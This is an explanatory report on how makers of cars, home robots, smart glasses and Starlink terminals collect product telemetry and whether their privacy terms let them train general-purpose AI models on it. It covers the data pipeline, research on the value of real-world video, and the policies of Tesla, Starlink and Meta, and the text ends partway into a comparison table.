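# Using data from customers' cars, robots and devices to train general-purpose AI models

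## What data do cars, robots and smart glasses send to their makers?

Product telemetry is the data a product sends back to its maker while people use it. Cars, home robots, smart glasses and satellite internet terminals all produce it. It can include battery readings, error logs, location, voice recordings and short video clips. Makers have long collected it to keep their products running and to improve them. Some of these makers now also build general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, or have close corporate ties to a developer that does. Training these models takes enormous amounts of text, sound and video, and customers' products can record a lot of sound and video.

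That makes repurposing possible, which means using data for a purpose other than the one the maker collected it for. A company can have a privacy policy that would allow this and a corporate tie that would make it simple without ever having repurposed any data.

### The main kinds of telemetry

Each maker sorts its data differently. Tesla's *Customer Privacy Notice* lists vehicle data, diagnostic data, infotainment data and "AI data", its name for what the car's cameras produce. Sorting data by what it describes works better across different products.

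Machine signals describe the product itself. A Tesla reports its speed, odometer reading, charging history, software version and the state of its components. Tesla says that by default, until an event such as a collision or a repair request, it either cannot read this data or keeps it separate from the owner's account and the vehicle identification number.

Location data is far more revealing, and the best-documented case concerns General Motors (GM). The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, alleged that GM recorded the precise position of some cars every three seconds through OnStar, its connected-car service. According to the complaint, GM then sold location and driving data without drivers' consent to consumer reporting agencies, whose reports insurers used to deny cover and set prices. GM settled, and the FTC has since made the order final. The FTC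 pointed out that location data can reveal a visit to a hospital. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the privacy regulators of the EU's member states, adds in *Connected vehicles & mobility data* (2026) that the places a driver visits might give away religion or sexual orientation.

Driver and cabin data describe the people in the car. Some of it comes from the controls. The GM order, for example, covers hard braking, seat-belt use, late-night driving and the radio station. Some comes from sensors pointed inwards, such as Tesla's cabin camera above the rear-view mirror, which checks whether the driver is watching the road while the driver-assistance system steers. The camera stays off until the owner uses a feature that needs it, and Tesla receives its data only if the owner also opts in to sharing.

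Outward-facing cameras record whatever surrounds a product, including bystanders, meaning people who neither own nor use it. Tesla's cars can send the company two kinds of clip from their external cameras, each no longer than 30 seconds. After a crash or an airbag deployment, the car automatically sends a clip labelled with its vehicle identification number and sometimes the time and place. The car also sends clips for fleet learning, which means improving a driving system with clips uploaded from many customers' cars, but only if the owner has switched on data sharing. Tesla says that nothing in a fleet-learning clip connects it to the owner or the car, though the clip may still show bystanders.

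Makers can collect voice data as sound, text or both. Under Meta's *AI Glasses Voice Privacy Notice* (2025), the company by default stores recordings and transcripts of what people say to the Meta AI assistant on its Ray-Ban and Oakley glasses for up to a year, and uses them to improve its products and train its speech technology. Human reviewers listen to some of the recordings, with the pitch altered to disguise the speaker. The recordings also pick up background sound, which can include the voices of people near the wearer. If the glasses start listening by mistake, Meta keeps that recording too, but deletes it within 90 days of detecting the error. For ordinary spoken commands, Tesla keeps a transcript but no audio.

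Usage logs record how people use a product and how often. Meta divides the logs from its glasses into two categories. The glasses automatically send "Essential Data", which covers battery condition, crashes, device temperature and how often the owner uses the glasses. Wearers choose whether to share "Additional Data" about which features they use and how. Meta uses this additional data mainly to develop new products. That choice does not cover the wearer's photos and videos, which follow separate rules.

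These kinds of data differ greatly in volume. According to Tesla's *Data Provision Disclosure*, telemetry and diagnostic logs may build up continuously while the car is in use, whereas a video clip takes up several megabytes and leaves the car only in limited circumstances. A developer of general-purpose models would value the video most, because a few seconds of street footage contain far more information about the world than months of battery readings.

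### On the device or on the maker's servers

Much of the data that a product's sensors collect never leaves the product. When a car keeps to its lane, its own computer finds the painted line in the camera image and works out the steering, so nobody outside the car needs to see the image. Tesla's driver-assistance features work this way by default. An upload puts a copy of the data on servers that the maker controls, where staff can label it, store it and use it for another purpose. The maker cannot add recordings that stay in the car to a training set on those servers.

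How much data a product uploads is largely a design decision. Roborock, which makes robot vacuum cleaners, says in its *Trust Center* (2026) that its robots recognise obstacles and spoken commands on board, that it trained the voice model only on recordings from its own laboratories, and that it trained obstacle recognition in simulated homes. It does collect maps, device status and anonymised usage information. Its rival Ecovacs trains its AI on photos and sound from customers' machines, as Schneier on Security's *Deebot Robot Vacuums Are Using Photos and Audio to Train Their AI* (2024) reported. Makers of more ambitious robots have a stronger motive to train AI on customers' data. TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers* reported that 1X tells buyers of NEO, its humanoid household robot, that data from real tasks builds the robot's "base intelligence". Buyers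 can opt out.

A product can also process data itself and send only the result. The EDPB gives the example of an insurer that charges careful drivers less. The car can assess braking and acceleration itself and send a single score, so the insurer never holds the raw driving data. The board wants makers to process data in the car wherever they can, and to ask during design whether they need to export it.

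Owners may find it hard to tell where a recording goes, because the same product can keep data on the device, send it to the maker, or both, depending on settings and events. Tesla says that where a car's data is stored depends on factors including the feature in use, power consumption and whether a safety-critical event has occurred. Meta (2025) says that its glasses generate data continuously and can store it on the glasses, the linked phone and Meta's own servers. In answers hosted by the retailer Sunglass Hut, Meta says that it does not use pictures in a phone's gallery to develop its AI. That protection no longer applies to a picture once the wearer shares it with the Meta AI assistant, which sends it to Meta's servers. Contractors sometimes review what users share with the assistant.

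These accounts of which data stays on the product and which leaves it come mostly from the makers, who have an interest in how they describe it. They are still the best public description of the products' design. The FTC's complaint against GM shows how much a customer's understanding can differ from a company's practice. One GM customer complained that they had signed up so that OnStar could track the car and had heard nothing about reports to a third party.

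### Why makers collect it

The most straightforward reason to collect this data is repair. An engineer can use a log of the seconds before a fault to find the cause without seeing the car, and if the fault is in the software, the maker can fix it in every car with one update. Safety is almost as straightforward a reason. A car can report a crash and its location so that an ambulance can be sent, and Meta monitors the temperature of its glasses because people wear them on their faces.

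Product improvement covers much more. It includes collecting statistics on which functions people use and which ones fail, and training software. A system that learns to recognise road signs needs examples of signs that are faded, tilted or half hidden by a tree, and a maker's own test cars encounter only a limited number of these. Tesla runs test cars, marked as its own, that film public streets to train and test its driver-assistance software, according to its *Fleet Validation Vehicle Privacy Notice* (2023). Customers' cars drive on far more roads, and the company does not pay for their drivers or fuel.

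Unlike repair, which ends when the fault is fixed, improvement has no end point, and companies often define it to include products that do not exist yet. Much of the dispute over repurposing customer data is about how broadly "improvement" should be defined.

### The terms

A general-purpose AI model is trained on broad data and can do many different tasks, unlike a model built only to drive a car. The EU's AI Act imposes special duties on companies that provide such models. The European Commission's *General FAQ* gives a rule of thumb for recognising them: training used more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps), and the model can generate language, or images or video from text. The Commission allows exceptions both ways because the deciding factor is whether the model can competently perform a wide range of tasks, so a network that only finds lane markings does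 not qualify, however much computing power was used to train it.

An affiliated lab is an AI developer tied to the product's maker by common ownership, common control, investment or merger. SpaceX, which sells Starlink satellite terminals, owns SpacexAI outright (Sharp, 2026, *4 Tech Brands Owned By SpaceX*). SpacexAI, called xAI until 2026, develops the chatbot Grok. Tesla, which shares its chief executive, Elon Musk, with SpaceX, offers Grok in its cars and remains a separate company for now. *SpaceX and Tesla mega-merger under discussion* (Rao and Hoffman, 2026) reported in October that the two might combine. By late November, *AI: SpaceX + Tesla, the Mega-Merger Roadmap* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter drawing on the Financial Times, described negotiations aimed at a deal before the end of the year.

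The remaining terms come from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Its *CHAPTER I General provisions* defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. A person counts as identifiable even if they can only be identified indirectly, for example through location data or an identification number. The EU is revising the GDPR, and *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* (White, October 2026) reports that the member states' governments want to keep this definition unchanged.

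The controller is the company that decides why and how to process personal data, and it is legally responsible for that processing. It must choose a purpose, meaning the reason for the processing, before it starts collecting data. Under the rule of purpose limitation, it may not later process the data in a way incompatible with that purpose. The controller also needs a legal basis, which must be one of the grounds listed in Article 6 of the GDPR. These include the person's consent, the performance of a contract with that person, and the company's own legitimate interests, provided that the person's interests do not outweigh them.

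### A thirty-second clip

In an invented example, a woman buys a car and, weeks later, switches on fleet learning in the settings menu. One morning she drives along a street where the lane markings have worn away and a van hides part of a road sign. The car uploads a 30-second clip because the carmaker collects such scenes to improve lane and sign recognition. The clip also shows another woman with a child outside a clinic, the number plates of two parked cars, and the front of a house.

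The carmaker's sister company builds a general model trained on video and language. A year later, the sister company asks for the archive of clips, including this one.

Even if the carmaker removed every link to the owner's account before storing the clip, the footage could still identify people. Someone could use a vehicle register to trace a number plate to the car's keeper, or match a house front to an address. Anyone who knows the woman outside the clinic could recognise her and guess why she was there. The lane-recognition software didn't need these details, and a driving system treats the woman and the child only as moving objects to avoid. A general video model, by contrast, learns to describe whole scenes, so the clinic, the child and the house are as useful for training it as the road.

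It is unclear whether the owner agreed. She turned on a setting that she thought was about driving, but a lawyer for the carmaker might point to broader wording in a notice she accepted when she bought the car.

Her answer may not settle whether the law permits the new use. In the EU, that depends on whether training a general model is compatible with the original purpose of improving lane recognition, and on which legal basis each of the two companies can claim. American law gives more weight to what the company told its customers, which was the core of the FTC's complaint against GM.

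The woman and the child did not accept any notice and had no menu where they could refuse. They do not know the clip exists. Even if they ask about it, the carmaker may be unable to find it if it has discarded the link between the clip and the car.

It is also not obvious how anyone else would find out about the transfer, which would take place between two companies' servers. The AI Act requires the provider of a general-purpose model to publish a summary of the content used in training, but an accurate summary could still lack the detail needed to identify data from a particular car on a particular street one morning.

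## How does a recording from a product become training data for a general model?

In the example of the worn lane markings, the clip has only reached the carmaker's servers. Turning it into training data for a general model takes several more steps. Carmakers already do most of them to train their own driving software, so a sister company that asked for the archive might receive clips already sorted and labelled.

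### From the road to the training set

The process begins with a trigger, a rule in the car's software that picks out the moments worth sending. Volkswagen Group's *Learning from data* lists the triggers for the company's European programme: the emergency braking assistant steps in, the driver brakes as hard as possible, or the driver swerves. The car then sends camera images, its speed, direction and steering angle, and whatever its sensors detected. It does not transmit continuously, and Volkswagen requires the customer's consent. The programme started with the Volkswagen brand. Eckardt's *Volkswagen Optimizes ADAS and AD With Data From Real Traffic Situations* reports that the group is extending it to around 40 European countries, with Audi, Škoda and Porsche among the brands to follow.

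Triggers like these fill the archive with near misses. Many will involve pedestrians and cyclists, and Volkswagen acknowledges that the cars may record them.

The car uploads the clip, and either the car or the maker's server removes details that point to the owner, such as the vehicle identification number. Crash clips are the exception. Tesla links those from its robotaxis to a Tesla account, according to its *Robotaxi Rider Privacy Notice*.

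Removing the identifiers can also erase the record of why the maker collected the clip. Electrek reproduced an older message in which Tesla assured owners that nobody could search its system for clips from a specific car. This protects an owner from curious employees, but it also means that nobody can look up what she agreed to, or delete her clips if she changes her mind, unless the maker attached the consent terms to each clip before removing the identifiers. Data may also stay linked to a car for longer than owners expect. The Drive's *You Should Be Worried About Tesla's Trove of Private Vehicle Data* reported that researchers had found a random number in Tesla's trip logs in place of the vehicle's own, and that this number could stay the same for weeks.

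Next, engineers discard clips that would add little to training. If a thousand commuters' cars film the same junction, a few of the recordings are enough. *Native Action-Prior Learning from Videos for World Action Models* (2026) describes this step for footage of people and robots handling objects. For two of their three collections, the researchers dropped short or poor recordings, based on camera motion, how active the robot's arm was and whether the hands were visible. They then removed near-duplicates. They cut their 1,054 hours of training video into about 1.41 million clips, each less than three seconds long.

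Labelling comes next, because a model learns more from a scene when text or measurements describe it. *XEmbodied* (Qian, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes the whole loop from the viewpoint of Xiaomi, which makes both cars and robots. Vehicles upload their recordings to the cloud, software finds and labels useful scenes, and the results improve the next version of the driving system. According to the paper, much of the data goes unused because the search relies on crude clues such as time, GPS position and vehicle state. It proposes instead using a vision-language model, which takes in images and text and answers in text, to find and describe scenes. A general model can therefore label a clip without training on it.

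Models already do much of this labelling. *PhysBrain* (Lin, Lian et al., 2025) used models to write questions and answers about short clips of first-person video, on topics such as the order of events, the position of objects and how a tool works. A rule-based program rejected answers that mentioned objects missing from the recording's object list, or hands that were out of view. People then audited a random sample.

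People are most likely to see the footage during review, labelling and auditing, while the other steps can run without anyone watching. Tesla says it periodically reviews anonymous data from its global fleet, and people review some of what Meta's glasses record. With automatic labelling, fewer people watch each clip, but auditors still have to look at the original footage to catch the labelling model's mistakes.

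The original purpose of a recording can also be lost during labelling. For each item, Lin and colleagues store the frames, the type of question, the question and answer, and the result of the check, which is enough to trace a bad label. A carmaker that wanted to respect the purpose of each clip would need to add a field for that purpose and keep that field whenever it merged its clips with other collections.

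Finally, a trained network called an encoder converts the frames into tokens, the small units of data that a model processes. Developers may use the tokens for pre-training, in which a model learns general patterns from an enormous mixed collection of data, or for fine-tuning, in which they continue training an already trained model on a smaller, selected set. In both, each batch of tokens slightly changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. The weights contain no list of the clips that changed them, so developers need their own records of where each clip came from and what its owner agreed to.

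### Four uses that are easy to confuse

Companies can use customers' clips to train software that only drives, and Tesla and Volkswagen both describe their programmes this way. Such a network may learn something about a clinic or a child in the clips, but it outputs only driving decisions and cannot describe the street.

A maker can also adapt a general model with product data for use in the product. Qian and colleagues similarly adapted Qwen3-VL, an openly available vision-language model, to driving and robot scenes, but they used existing research datasets instead of customers' clips. *Qwen-VLA* (2026) describes adapting a general model to control robots, with general images and text (about 3.4% of all tokens) mixed in so that it would not lose its earlier skills. This kind of adaptation changes a copy of the model, so the original, which other people may be using for homework or legal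 research, stays as it was.

This report is about general models that a company trains on product data and then offers for any use. Training on the clinic clip could help such a model answer a stranger's question about another street, or generate a video of one. EU rules distinguish this use from adaptation. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) requires the provider of a general model to state whether it trained the model on data from users' interactions with its other products. The same part of the template excludes customer data used to fine-tune a model for specific purposes.

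Abilities can also move in the opposite direction, from a general model into a product. Waymo, the robotaxi company, builds on models from Google, its sister company under Alphabet. The presence of a general model in a car is therefore not evidence that the car's recordings trained it. Grok, the assistant in Tesla's cars, shows why people confuse the two directions. According to Tesla, SpacexAI processes what drivers say to Grok under its own privacy notice, and the conversations remain anonymous to Tesla. Grok therefore adds a new way for drivers' conversations to leave the car, while camera clips are sent separately and have their own consent setting.

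### A million hours, counted in clips

The Commission's template has three bands for the amount of training video, the highest being "More than 1 million hours". A million hours is equivalent to 120 million single-camera clips of 30 seconds. If a million cars each sent one clip a week, they would reach that total in about two years and four months. If each car sent footage from eight cameras at once, they would reach it with 15 million recorded events.

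The number of tokens depends on how often the developer samples the video and at what resolution. Gemini models sample one frame per second by default, according to Google's developer guide *Video understanding*. Each frame takes 66 tokens at low resolution or 258 at higher resolution, and each second of sound adds 32. Google puts the total at about 100 or 300 tokens per second of video, including extra data such as timestamps. Developers can also choose a higher frame rate, such as five frames per second.

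| Sampling | Tokens per 30-second clip | Tokens in 120 million clips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 frame per second, low resolution | about 3,000 | about 360 billion |
| 1 frame per second, higher resolution | about 9,000 | about 1.1 trillion |
| 5 frames per second, higher resolution | about 40,000 | about 4.8 trillion |

These figures are for video that a developer feeds into a finished Gemini model, and a lab may sample its training video differently. At one frame per second, a car moving at 50 kilometres per hour travels almost 14 metres between frames, and a child could step off the kerb in that time. A lab teaching a model how traffic moves would probably sample more frames per second.

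The template's top band for text starts at 10 trillion tokens. In *EU AI Act Training Transparency*, Maynard found that Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.5 fall in that band, as does SmolLM3, an open model with only 3 billion parameters. At the sparsest setting, a million hours of customers' clips would be less than 4% of the band's minimum. Even a very large fleet archive would therefore add little to the amount of data used to train a leading model. The archive's value would have to come from content that is scarce elsewhere.

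A lab could also collect a million hours of video without customers. At about 2,000 working hours a year, that would take 500 people filming full-time for a year. Dyna Robotics announced in August 2026 that it had trained a robot model on more than a million hours of first-person video. The footage came from data partners and the company's own operation, according to *A Million Hours of Human Video, Zero Robot Frames* in the newsletter topicqueue.

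### What real-world footage adds

The clearest evidence comes from robots. In *GigaWorld-Policy-0.6* (2026), researchers kept the robot data, the model and the number of training steps constant and varied only the amount of first-person video of people using their hands, from none to 7,831 hours. The robot's success rate rose with every increase. With only 20 trials on each of four tasks, the trend is more reliable than any single score.

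Two other studies found that the gains follow a regular curve. In *HumanScale* (2026), researchers increased the video from 100 to 5,000 hours and fitted the robot's error in predicting actions to a simple formula:

L = a − b ln(D)

Here L is the error, D is the number of hours, and a and b are constants estimated from the results. Each doubling of the footage reduces the error by the same amount, so going from 2,500 to 5,000 hours helps about as much as going from 100 to 200, but takes 25 times as much extra footage. The error was still falling at 5,000 hours. *EgoScale* (2026) found an almost perfect fit to the same kind of curve with up to 20,000 hours, this time for predicting human hand movements. NVIDIA reports that the resulting robot system improved the average success rate by 54% over a baseline.

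Dyna Robotics tested the largest amount of video. Average success on a set of 14 tasks was 20% with 1,000 hours of video, 28% with 10,000, 45% with 100,000 and 53% with a million, according to topicqueue. Success on one of the tasks, turning a key in a lockbox, stayed at zero until the last increase, when it reached 90%. Dyna designed, ran and scored these tests itself. Results like the lockbox task explain why a developer might want more footage even though the average gains are flattening.

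More footage helps only if the labels are good. Ordinary video does not record the movements a robot would need to make, so researchers have to estimate them. *LAPT-Scale* (2026) trained a model to infer these movements from changes between frames, and the robot's success rate rose from 63.3% with 1,000 hours of video to 80.0% with 3,000 and 85.0% with 5,000. With estimates of hand motion instead, performance improved up to 3,000 hours and then fell to 55.0% at 5,000, which the paper suggests may be due to noise in the estimates. Studies disagree on how human video compares with recordings of robots. In *HumanNet* (2026), 1,000 hours of first-person video gave a model about as good a start as 100 hours of robot data, whereas *HumanScale*, which trained on equal amounts of each, concluded that first-person video can give the better start.

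Lin and colleagues tested models on controlling a robot arm and on answering questions about a scene, which is closer to what a general model does. They trained an open model, Qwen3-VL-8B, on their questions about first-person video. Its score then rose from 65.9 to 69.7 on EgoThink, a test of first-person understanding, and from 40.5 to 46.9 on EgoPlan-Benchmark2, which tests whether a model can choose the next step in a task. When they used the model to control a simulated robot, the success rate rose from 56.3% to 67.4%. However, a smaller version's score on EgoThink's reasoning questions fell from 71.0 to 66.0. The researchers had also mixed in an equal amount of general image-and-text data, so the first-person video may not account for all of the gains. But removing the largest household collection lowered the results, which suggests that the footage mattered.

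In *EgoP²C*, Li, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) trained two open models to plan what to look for in first-person video, examine the video and combine the findings. The models' scores on three tests of spatial reasoning in such video rose by an average of 9.2 and 7.5 percentage points. The improvement reflects the training method as much as the footage.

Driving data adds less than one might expect from these figures. Qian and colleagues trained their vision-language model on driving and robot questions, then tested it on held-out material. On DriveBench, a driving test, its score rose only from 46.2 to 47.1. On Ego3D-Bench, a test of spatial understanding across several camera views, its accuracy fell from 53.2% to 49.7%, although its numerical estimates became about a third more accurate. The model improved much more, scoring 57.3 on DriveBench, when the researchers also added components that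 supply it with three-dimensional geometry and the output of detection software.

Training on driving data can also make a general model worse. In *Towards Zero-Shot Transfer Across Embodiments For Driving VLAs* (2026), researchers trained a small general model to drive using public datasets. Its accuracy on questions about traffic scenes dropped from 29.2% to 11.1% with one dataset and 7.0% with two. When they added a set of driving questions, which made up about 10% of the training samples, accuracy rose to 60.2%, but they expected a high score because the training questions had the same format as the test. A lab that trained a general model on raw fleet footage without good descriptions could make it worse.

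The video sources named in these studies are research collections, data partners and footage that companies recorded themselves. The studies show that real-world video is useful, but they do not measure what customers' recordings would add to a chatbot that already trains on a vast amount of online video.

### The safety argument

The best reason to use customers' recordings is that they contain dangers a company cannot easily stage. Volkswagen argues that real driving situations are far more useful than prototypes or simulations for improving driver assistance. Its example is a car that detects children playing near the road and builds up brake pressure before one runs out.

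An advocate of wider use could further argue that if the clips stay with one carmaker, only its customers benefit. A general model trained on them could help a delivery robot, a rival's car or an assistant for blind pedestrians recognise the same danger. General models may also be useful for driving. In the driving-data study above, adding the questions about traffic scenes slightly improved the model's predictions of where the car would go.

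But that result supports adapting a general model for the car, which a maker can do without giving its clips to a lab that sells a general-purpose model. The wider argument would need evidence that roads or homes become safer because the general model itself trained on customers' recordings, and the experiments so far do not test that. The argument is also much stronger for events that nobody can ethically stage, such as a child's near miss with a car, than for activities a lab can pay people to film themselves doing, such as folding laundry or walking down a street.

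Improving safety does not require every detail in a recording, even of a dangerous moment. Volkswagen says that individual information about people in traffic is not relevant to its programme. If that is right, a carmaker could blur faces before training without losing much, though a blurred person can sometimes still be recognised.

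## Which companies allow themselves to use product data for general AI training?

Privacy policies vary widely in whether they let companies train general AI models on customers' data. Since January 2026, Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, has reserved the right to train AI models on customers' personal information and to let outside companies do the same. By default, Meta uses what people say to its AI glasses to improve its AI. Tesla says the video from customers' cars is for driving software, but a loosely worded clause on non-personal data could allow much broader use. Makers of household robots mostly describe using data to train the robots themselves.

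A policy shows only what a company allows itself to do, but news reports often treat it as evidence of what the company does. *Starlink's now using customer data for AI training* (Jud, 2026) and *Starlink uses personal data of 9 million users* (apd.cat, 2026) both present the training as fact in their titles, but their only evidence is the wording of Starlink's new policy.

### Starlink

On 26 November 2025, Starlink replaced its May 2023 privacy policy, which applied only to its website, with a global policy for all its services. Duong (2025), in *Starlink globalizes its policies and adds specificities for Nigeria and South Korea*, recorded the change for Open Terms Archive, a project that tracks companies' terms. The new policy let Starlink use de-identified data, which has had identifying personal details removed, for "any purpose" the law permits.

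Reuters' *Musk's Starlink updates privacy policy to allow consumer data to train AI* reports that an archived copy of the November version did not mention AI training. Starlink could arguably have trained a model on de-identified data even then, since the policy allowed its use for "any purpose." The next version extended the permission to personal information.

Starlink published that version on 15 January 2026. It now says that it may use personal information "to train our machine learning or artificial intelligence models". *Starlink allows third-party collaborators to use personal information globally* (Duong, 2026) reports that the purposes of this training include improving products, marketing and customer relationships. The wording does not limit "our" models to those that run the network, so they could also include a customer-service chatbot or a system that writes advertisements.

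Starlink also added "third-party collaborators" to the affiliates and service providers with which it may share data. According to Jud, the policy allows these collaborators to use the data for AI training only "in limited cases", but those cases can include "their own independent purposes". Suppliers usually can't use customer data for their own purposes. Tesla, for example, says that companies it hires to provide services may not use customers' personal data for anything else.

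Starlink does not define these collaborators or name any of them. Its *South Korea Privacy Notice* (2025) is much more specific. It lists 18 outside services, from Google Cloud for storage to DHL for deliveries, along with what data each one receives and why. None of them is listed as receiving data to train an AI model.

That notice also makes it hard for Korean customers to tell whether the new training clause applies to them. It dates from 3 December 2025, six weeks before the global policy changed. It overrides the global policy wherever the two conflict, but refers customers to the global policy to find out what their data is used for.

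Elon Musk's social network X had already used the term "collaborators" when it allowed such third parties to train AI models on its users' data from 15 November 2024 (Morris 2024). Morris took this to mean that X could license data to outside companies, as Reddit does, and noted that the income would be welcome because advertising revenue had fallen. Starlink may be planning similar deals. In January it also deleted a statement that it was not knowingly selling user information. Duong asks whether it now does, though the deletion is not evidence of a sale.

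#### Which Starlink data?

Starlink's policy does not make clear which data the company would use for training, according to Reuters. The company collects location, contact and credit card information, IP addresses, and "communication data" that includes audio and visual information. Customers might reasonably fear that this includes their video calls over the satellite link.

The Korean notice suggests a narrower meaning. Its entry for communication information includes files that customers upload or email, and "the contents of your communications with us". The words "with us" point to support calls and emails rather than internet traffic through the dish. But the entry begins with "audio, electronic, or visual information", and the wording doesn't clearly limit that phrase to contact with Starlink.

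Starlink also collects measurements of the connection, such as speed, delay, the dish's orientation, obstructions in its view of the sky and the quality of the home Wi-Fi. These would help engineers improve the network but add little to a chatbot. Support conversations would be more useful for training a chatbot because they contain customers' real questions and the answers they received.

apd.cat reports that, on a page separate from the policy, Starlink says that it will not share browsing history, individual habits or location with AI models. 961today, summarising a report by CNET, gives the same assurance. Jud found no sign in the policy that Starlink stores the websites its customers visit. Encryption adds some protection, since most sites use it and an internet provider generally can't read what passes over an encrypted connection. The provider can still see a good deal about which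 sites a customer visits and when, so the assurance about browsing history matters.

#### What the opt-out covers

Starlink opts customers in to AI training by default, but they can opt out in their account settings. It is unclear whether opting out stops all training, because the policy describes the choice as opting out of "artificial intelligence model training by third-party collaborators". Taken literally, this covers only training by other companies, so Starlink could still train its own models on the data of customers who opt out.

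Reuters described the opt-out more broadly, as applying both to Starlink's own training and to sharing with collaborators. According to apd.cat and 961today, customers untick a box under privacy preferences, and Starlink confirms that it will not use their data to train AI. If that is right, the setting protects customers more than the policy promises. The instructions are also confusing, because the policy says to "check the relevant option", while both sites say to uncheck it.

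The narrower reading has mattered more since SpaceX bought SpacexAI in February 2026, because a lab inside the group may not count as a third party.

SpaceX could clear up much of this by defining "collaborators" and stating what the opt-out covers in its policy. It did not respond when Reuters asked for comment in January. Anupam Chander, a technology law professor at Georgetown University, told Reuters that companies often have legitimate uses for such data, but that in this case there was no clear limit on them.

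### Tesla

Tesla says in its customer notice, updated in February 2026, that it uses customers' data for fleet learning, which teaches its cars to recognise "things like lane lines, street signs and traffic light positions". It also tells owners that their own cars will drive themselves better as it learns more about road conditions. It doesn't mention a chatbot or any other general model in that passage.

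Tesla's Data Sharing menu, where owners switch fleet learning on or off, has separate choices for driving-assistance data, road data, the cabin camera and sound. Owners who share sound can send Tesla recordings of up to a minute, and Tesla makes the owner responsible for getting everyone else in the car to consent. Tesla does not receive recordings from the dashcam or from Sentry Mode, which films around a parked car when it detects a threat.

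Further down in the notice, Tesla says that it may collect, use and share information that "does not, on its own, personally identify you" "for any purpose", and gives research, industry analysis and product improvement as examples. It also says that fleet-learning clips "remain anonymous". If that makes the clips non-personal, the "any purpose" clause would let Tesla train a general model on them, or share them with a company that wants to.

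The clause begins with the words "Except as described here", and Tesla describes fleet learning in detail, with a purpose and a consent setting. Owners could argue that this description limits what Tesla may do with the clips. Tesla could reply that it explained why it collects the clips but never promised to use them only for driving. Tesla has the stronger argument on the wording alone, but the notice is ambiguous enough that an owner who switched on Data Sharing could fairly say they had agreed only to better driving software.

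The clause is also broader than it looks, because "you" means Tesla's customer. A clip that shows a stranger's face or number plate does not identify the owner, so Tesla could treat it as non-personal under its own wording. Tesla's firmest promises, that it never sells personal data and that suppliers may not reuse the personal data they receive, do not cover data it classes as non-personal.

Even personal data has many permitted uses. Tesla says it may use customers' information to conduct research and to "develop and promote new products and services". It can also change its privacy notice by posting a new version with a new date, although it says it sometimes notifies customers in other ways, such as by email. An owner who turned on Data Sharing several years ago may therefore be subject to terms they have never read.

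Tesla lets most robotaxi riders choose whether to share recordings from the cabin camera and microphone. Riders in the invitation-only early access programme have no such choice by default, and Tesla collects exterior video, cabin video and sound for "product testing, research and development". Tesla calls these practices temporary. The notice for riders contains the same "any purpose" clause as the notice for owners.

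#### Grok in the car

Tesla began installing the Grok chatbot in new cars on 12 July 2025 (Mathews, 2025, *Elon Musk's latest blending of business interests puts his Grok AI chatbot*). Conversations with Grok fall under its developer's privacy policy, not Tesla's. When the installations began, that policy allowed the developer to collect user content and share data with its "related companies".

Mathews asked what else the developer would receive, and whether, once a driver had opened Grok, it would listen to everything people said in the car. Neither company responded. Mathews also found that Tesla had not updated its privacy policy to cover Grok.

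Tesla has since added a passage on the Grok assistant. Drivers can log in to keep their history across devices or use Grok as a guest, and they can choose whether to share their precise location with it. SpacexAI's policy still determines whether their conversations may be used to train Grok, and turning off Tesla's Data Sharing does not necessarily opt a driver out of that training.

### Meta's AI glasses

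Meta makes general AI models itself, so it wouldn't need to send recordings from its glasses to another company to train on them. Its voice notice, in effect since July 2025, says that Meta uses stored recordings and transcripts to improve products including the Meta AI assistant "and related technologies". Meta also trains speech recognition on the recordings, but that is not a general model. Improving the assistant could include training the general model behind it, and the notice doesn't rule this out.

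Wearers of an older model, Ray-Ban Stories, have more control. They can use the voice controls without letting Meta store their recordings. If they refuse storage, Meta deletes each recording as soon as it has processed it and does not use it to improve products, although it still uses the text transcripts. Meta describes no such setting for the newer glasses. It can use their recordings and transcripts to improve its products until the wearer deletes them in the Meta AI app, so a wearer who wants to keep recordings out of training has to keep deleting them.

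Photos and videos are better protected as long as the wearer doesn't share them. Meta promises not to use pictures in the phone's gallery to develop its AI, and Sunglass Hut's *Privacy on Meta AI glasses*, a set of answers for sales staff, says this includes pictures taken with a voice command. If the wearer shares a picture with the Meta AI assistant, Meta's AI policy applies instead.

The same document tells staff to acknowledge customers' concerns honestly, "shifting the focus to photo privacy" and to the recording light as customers become more confident. Meta can make its most reassuring promise about photos. A customer who mainly wanted to know about voice recordings might hear mostly about photos.

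According to Sunglass Hut, the model behind the AI features in Meta's glasses was not trained on information from people who use Meta's apps in the EU. Since 27 May 2026, however, Meta has used people's interactions with Meta AI in the EU, by "voice or otherwise", to improve its AI. Meta's examples of interactions are messages to AI chats, questions, and images that people ask it to generate. They do not include photos that wearers submit with a question, though such a photo is hard to separate from the question. Meta says that it does not train generative AI on private messages with friends and family.

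Other companies' terms also vary by region. Naidu (2026), in *Trends in AI data collection by Big Tech and regulatory responses*, found that LinkedIn was already training AI on members' data in the United States when it extended the practice to the EU, the UK and several other places in 2025, with an opt-out. Under a December 2025 policy update, Meta began using conversations with its AI tools to personalise advertising and content on Facebook and Instagram. It gave Americans no opt-out but excluded the EU, the UK and South Korea from the change. A policy reported in the news may therefore not apply where a customer lives.

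### Robots for the home

Makers of household robots describe narrower uses, although a robot's training can itself become very broad. 1X uses data from its humanoid NEO to build a "base intelligence", which most obviously means a model that all NEO robots share. But a household robot has to understand speech, recognise thousands of objects and plan unfamiliar chores. If its model became capable enough, it might count as general-purpose, even though 1X had not sent the recordings to anyone else. Buyers can't tell from the phrase "base intelligence" whether 1X would then offer the model for other uses.

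The robot vacuum maker Ecovacs has used photos and sound from customers' homes, which shows that a maker of fairly simple machines may still want this material. Roborock, another robot vacuum maker, clearly explains how it built two features without customers' recordings, but that explanation does not commit it to doing the same for future models.

Xiaomi sells cars and household devices and also develops general AI models, so it could use customer data in all of these ways within one company. Qian and colleagues describe uploads used for its driving system, but their paper covers the engineering and does not establish what Xiaomi's customers have agreed to.

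### The terms side by side

In the last column of this table, "allowed" means the company's own wording permits the training, whether or not any has taken place. "Unclear" means the wording can be read in more than one way.

| Product | Data | Stated purpose | Default | General training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starlink (January 2026) | Personal information, for Starlink's own models | Training AI for purposes that include product improvement and marketing | On; the opt-out may not cover it | Allowed |
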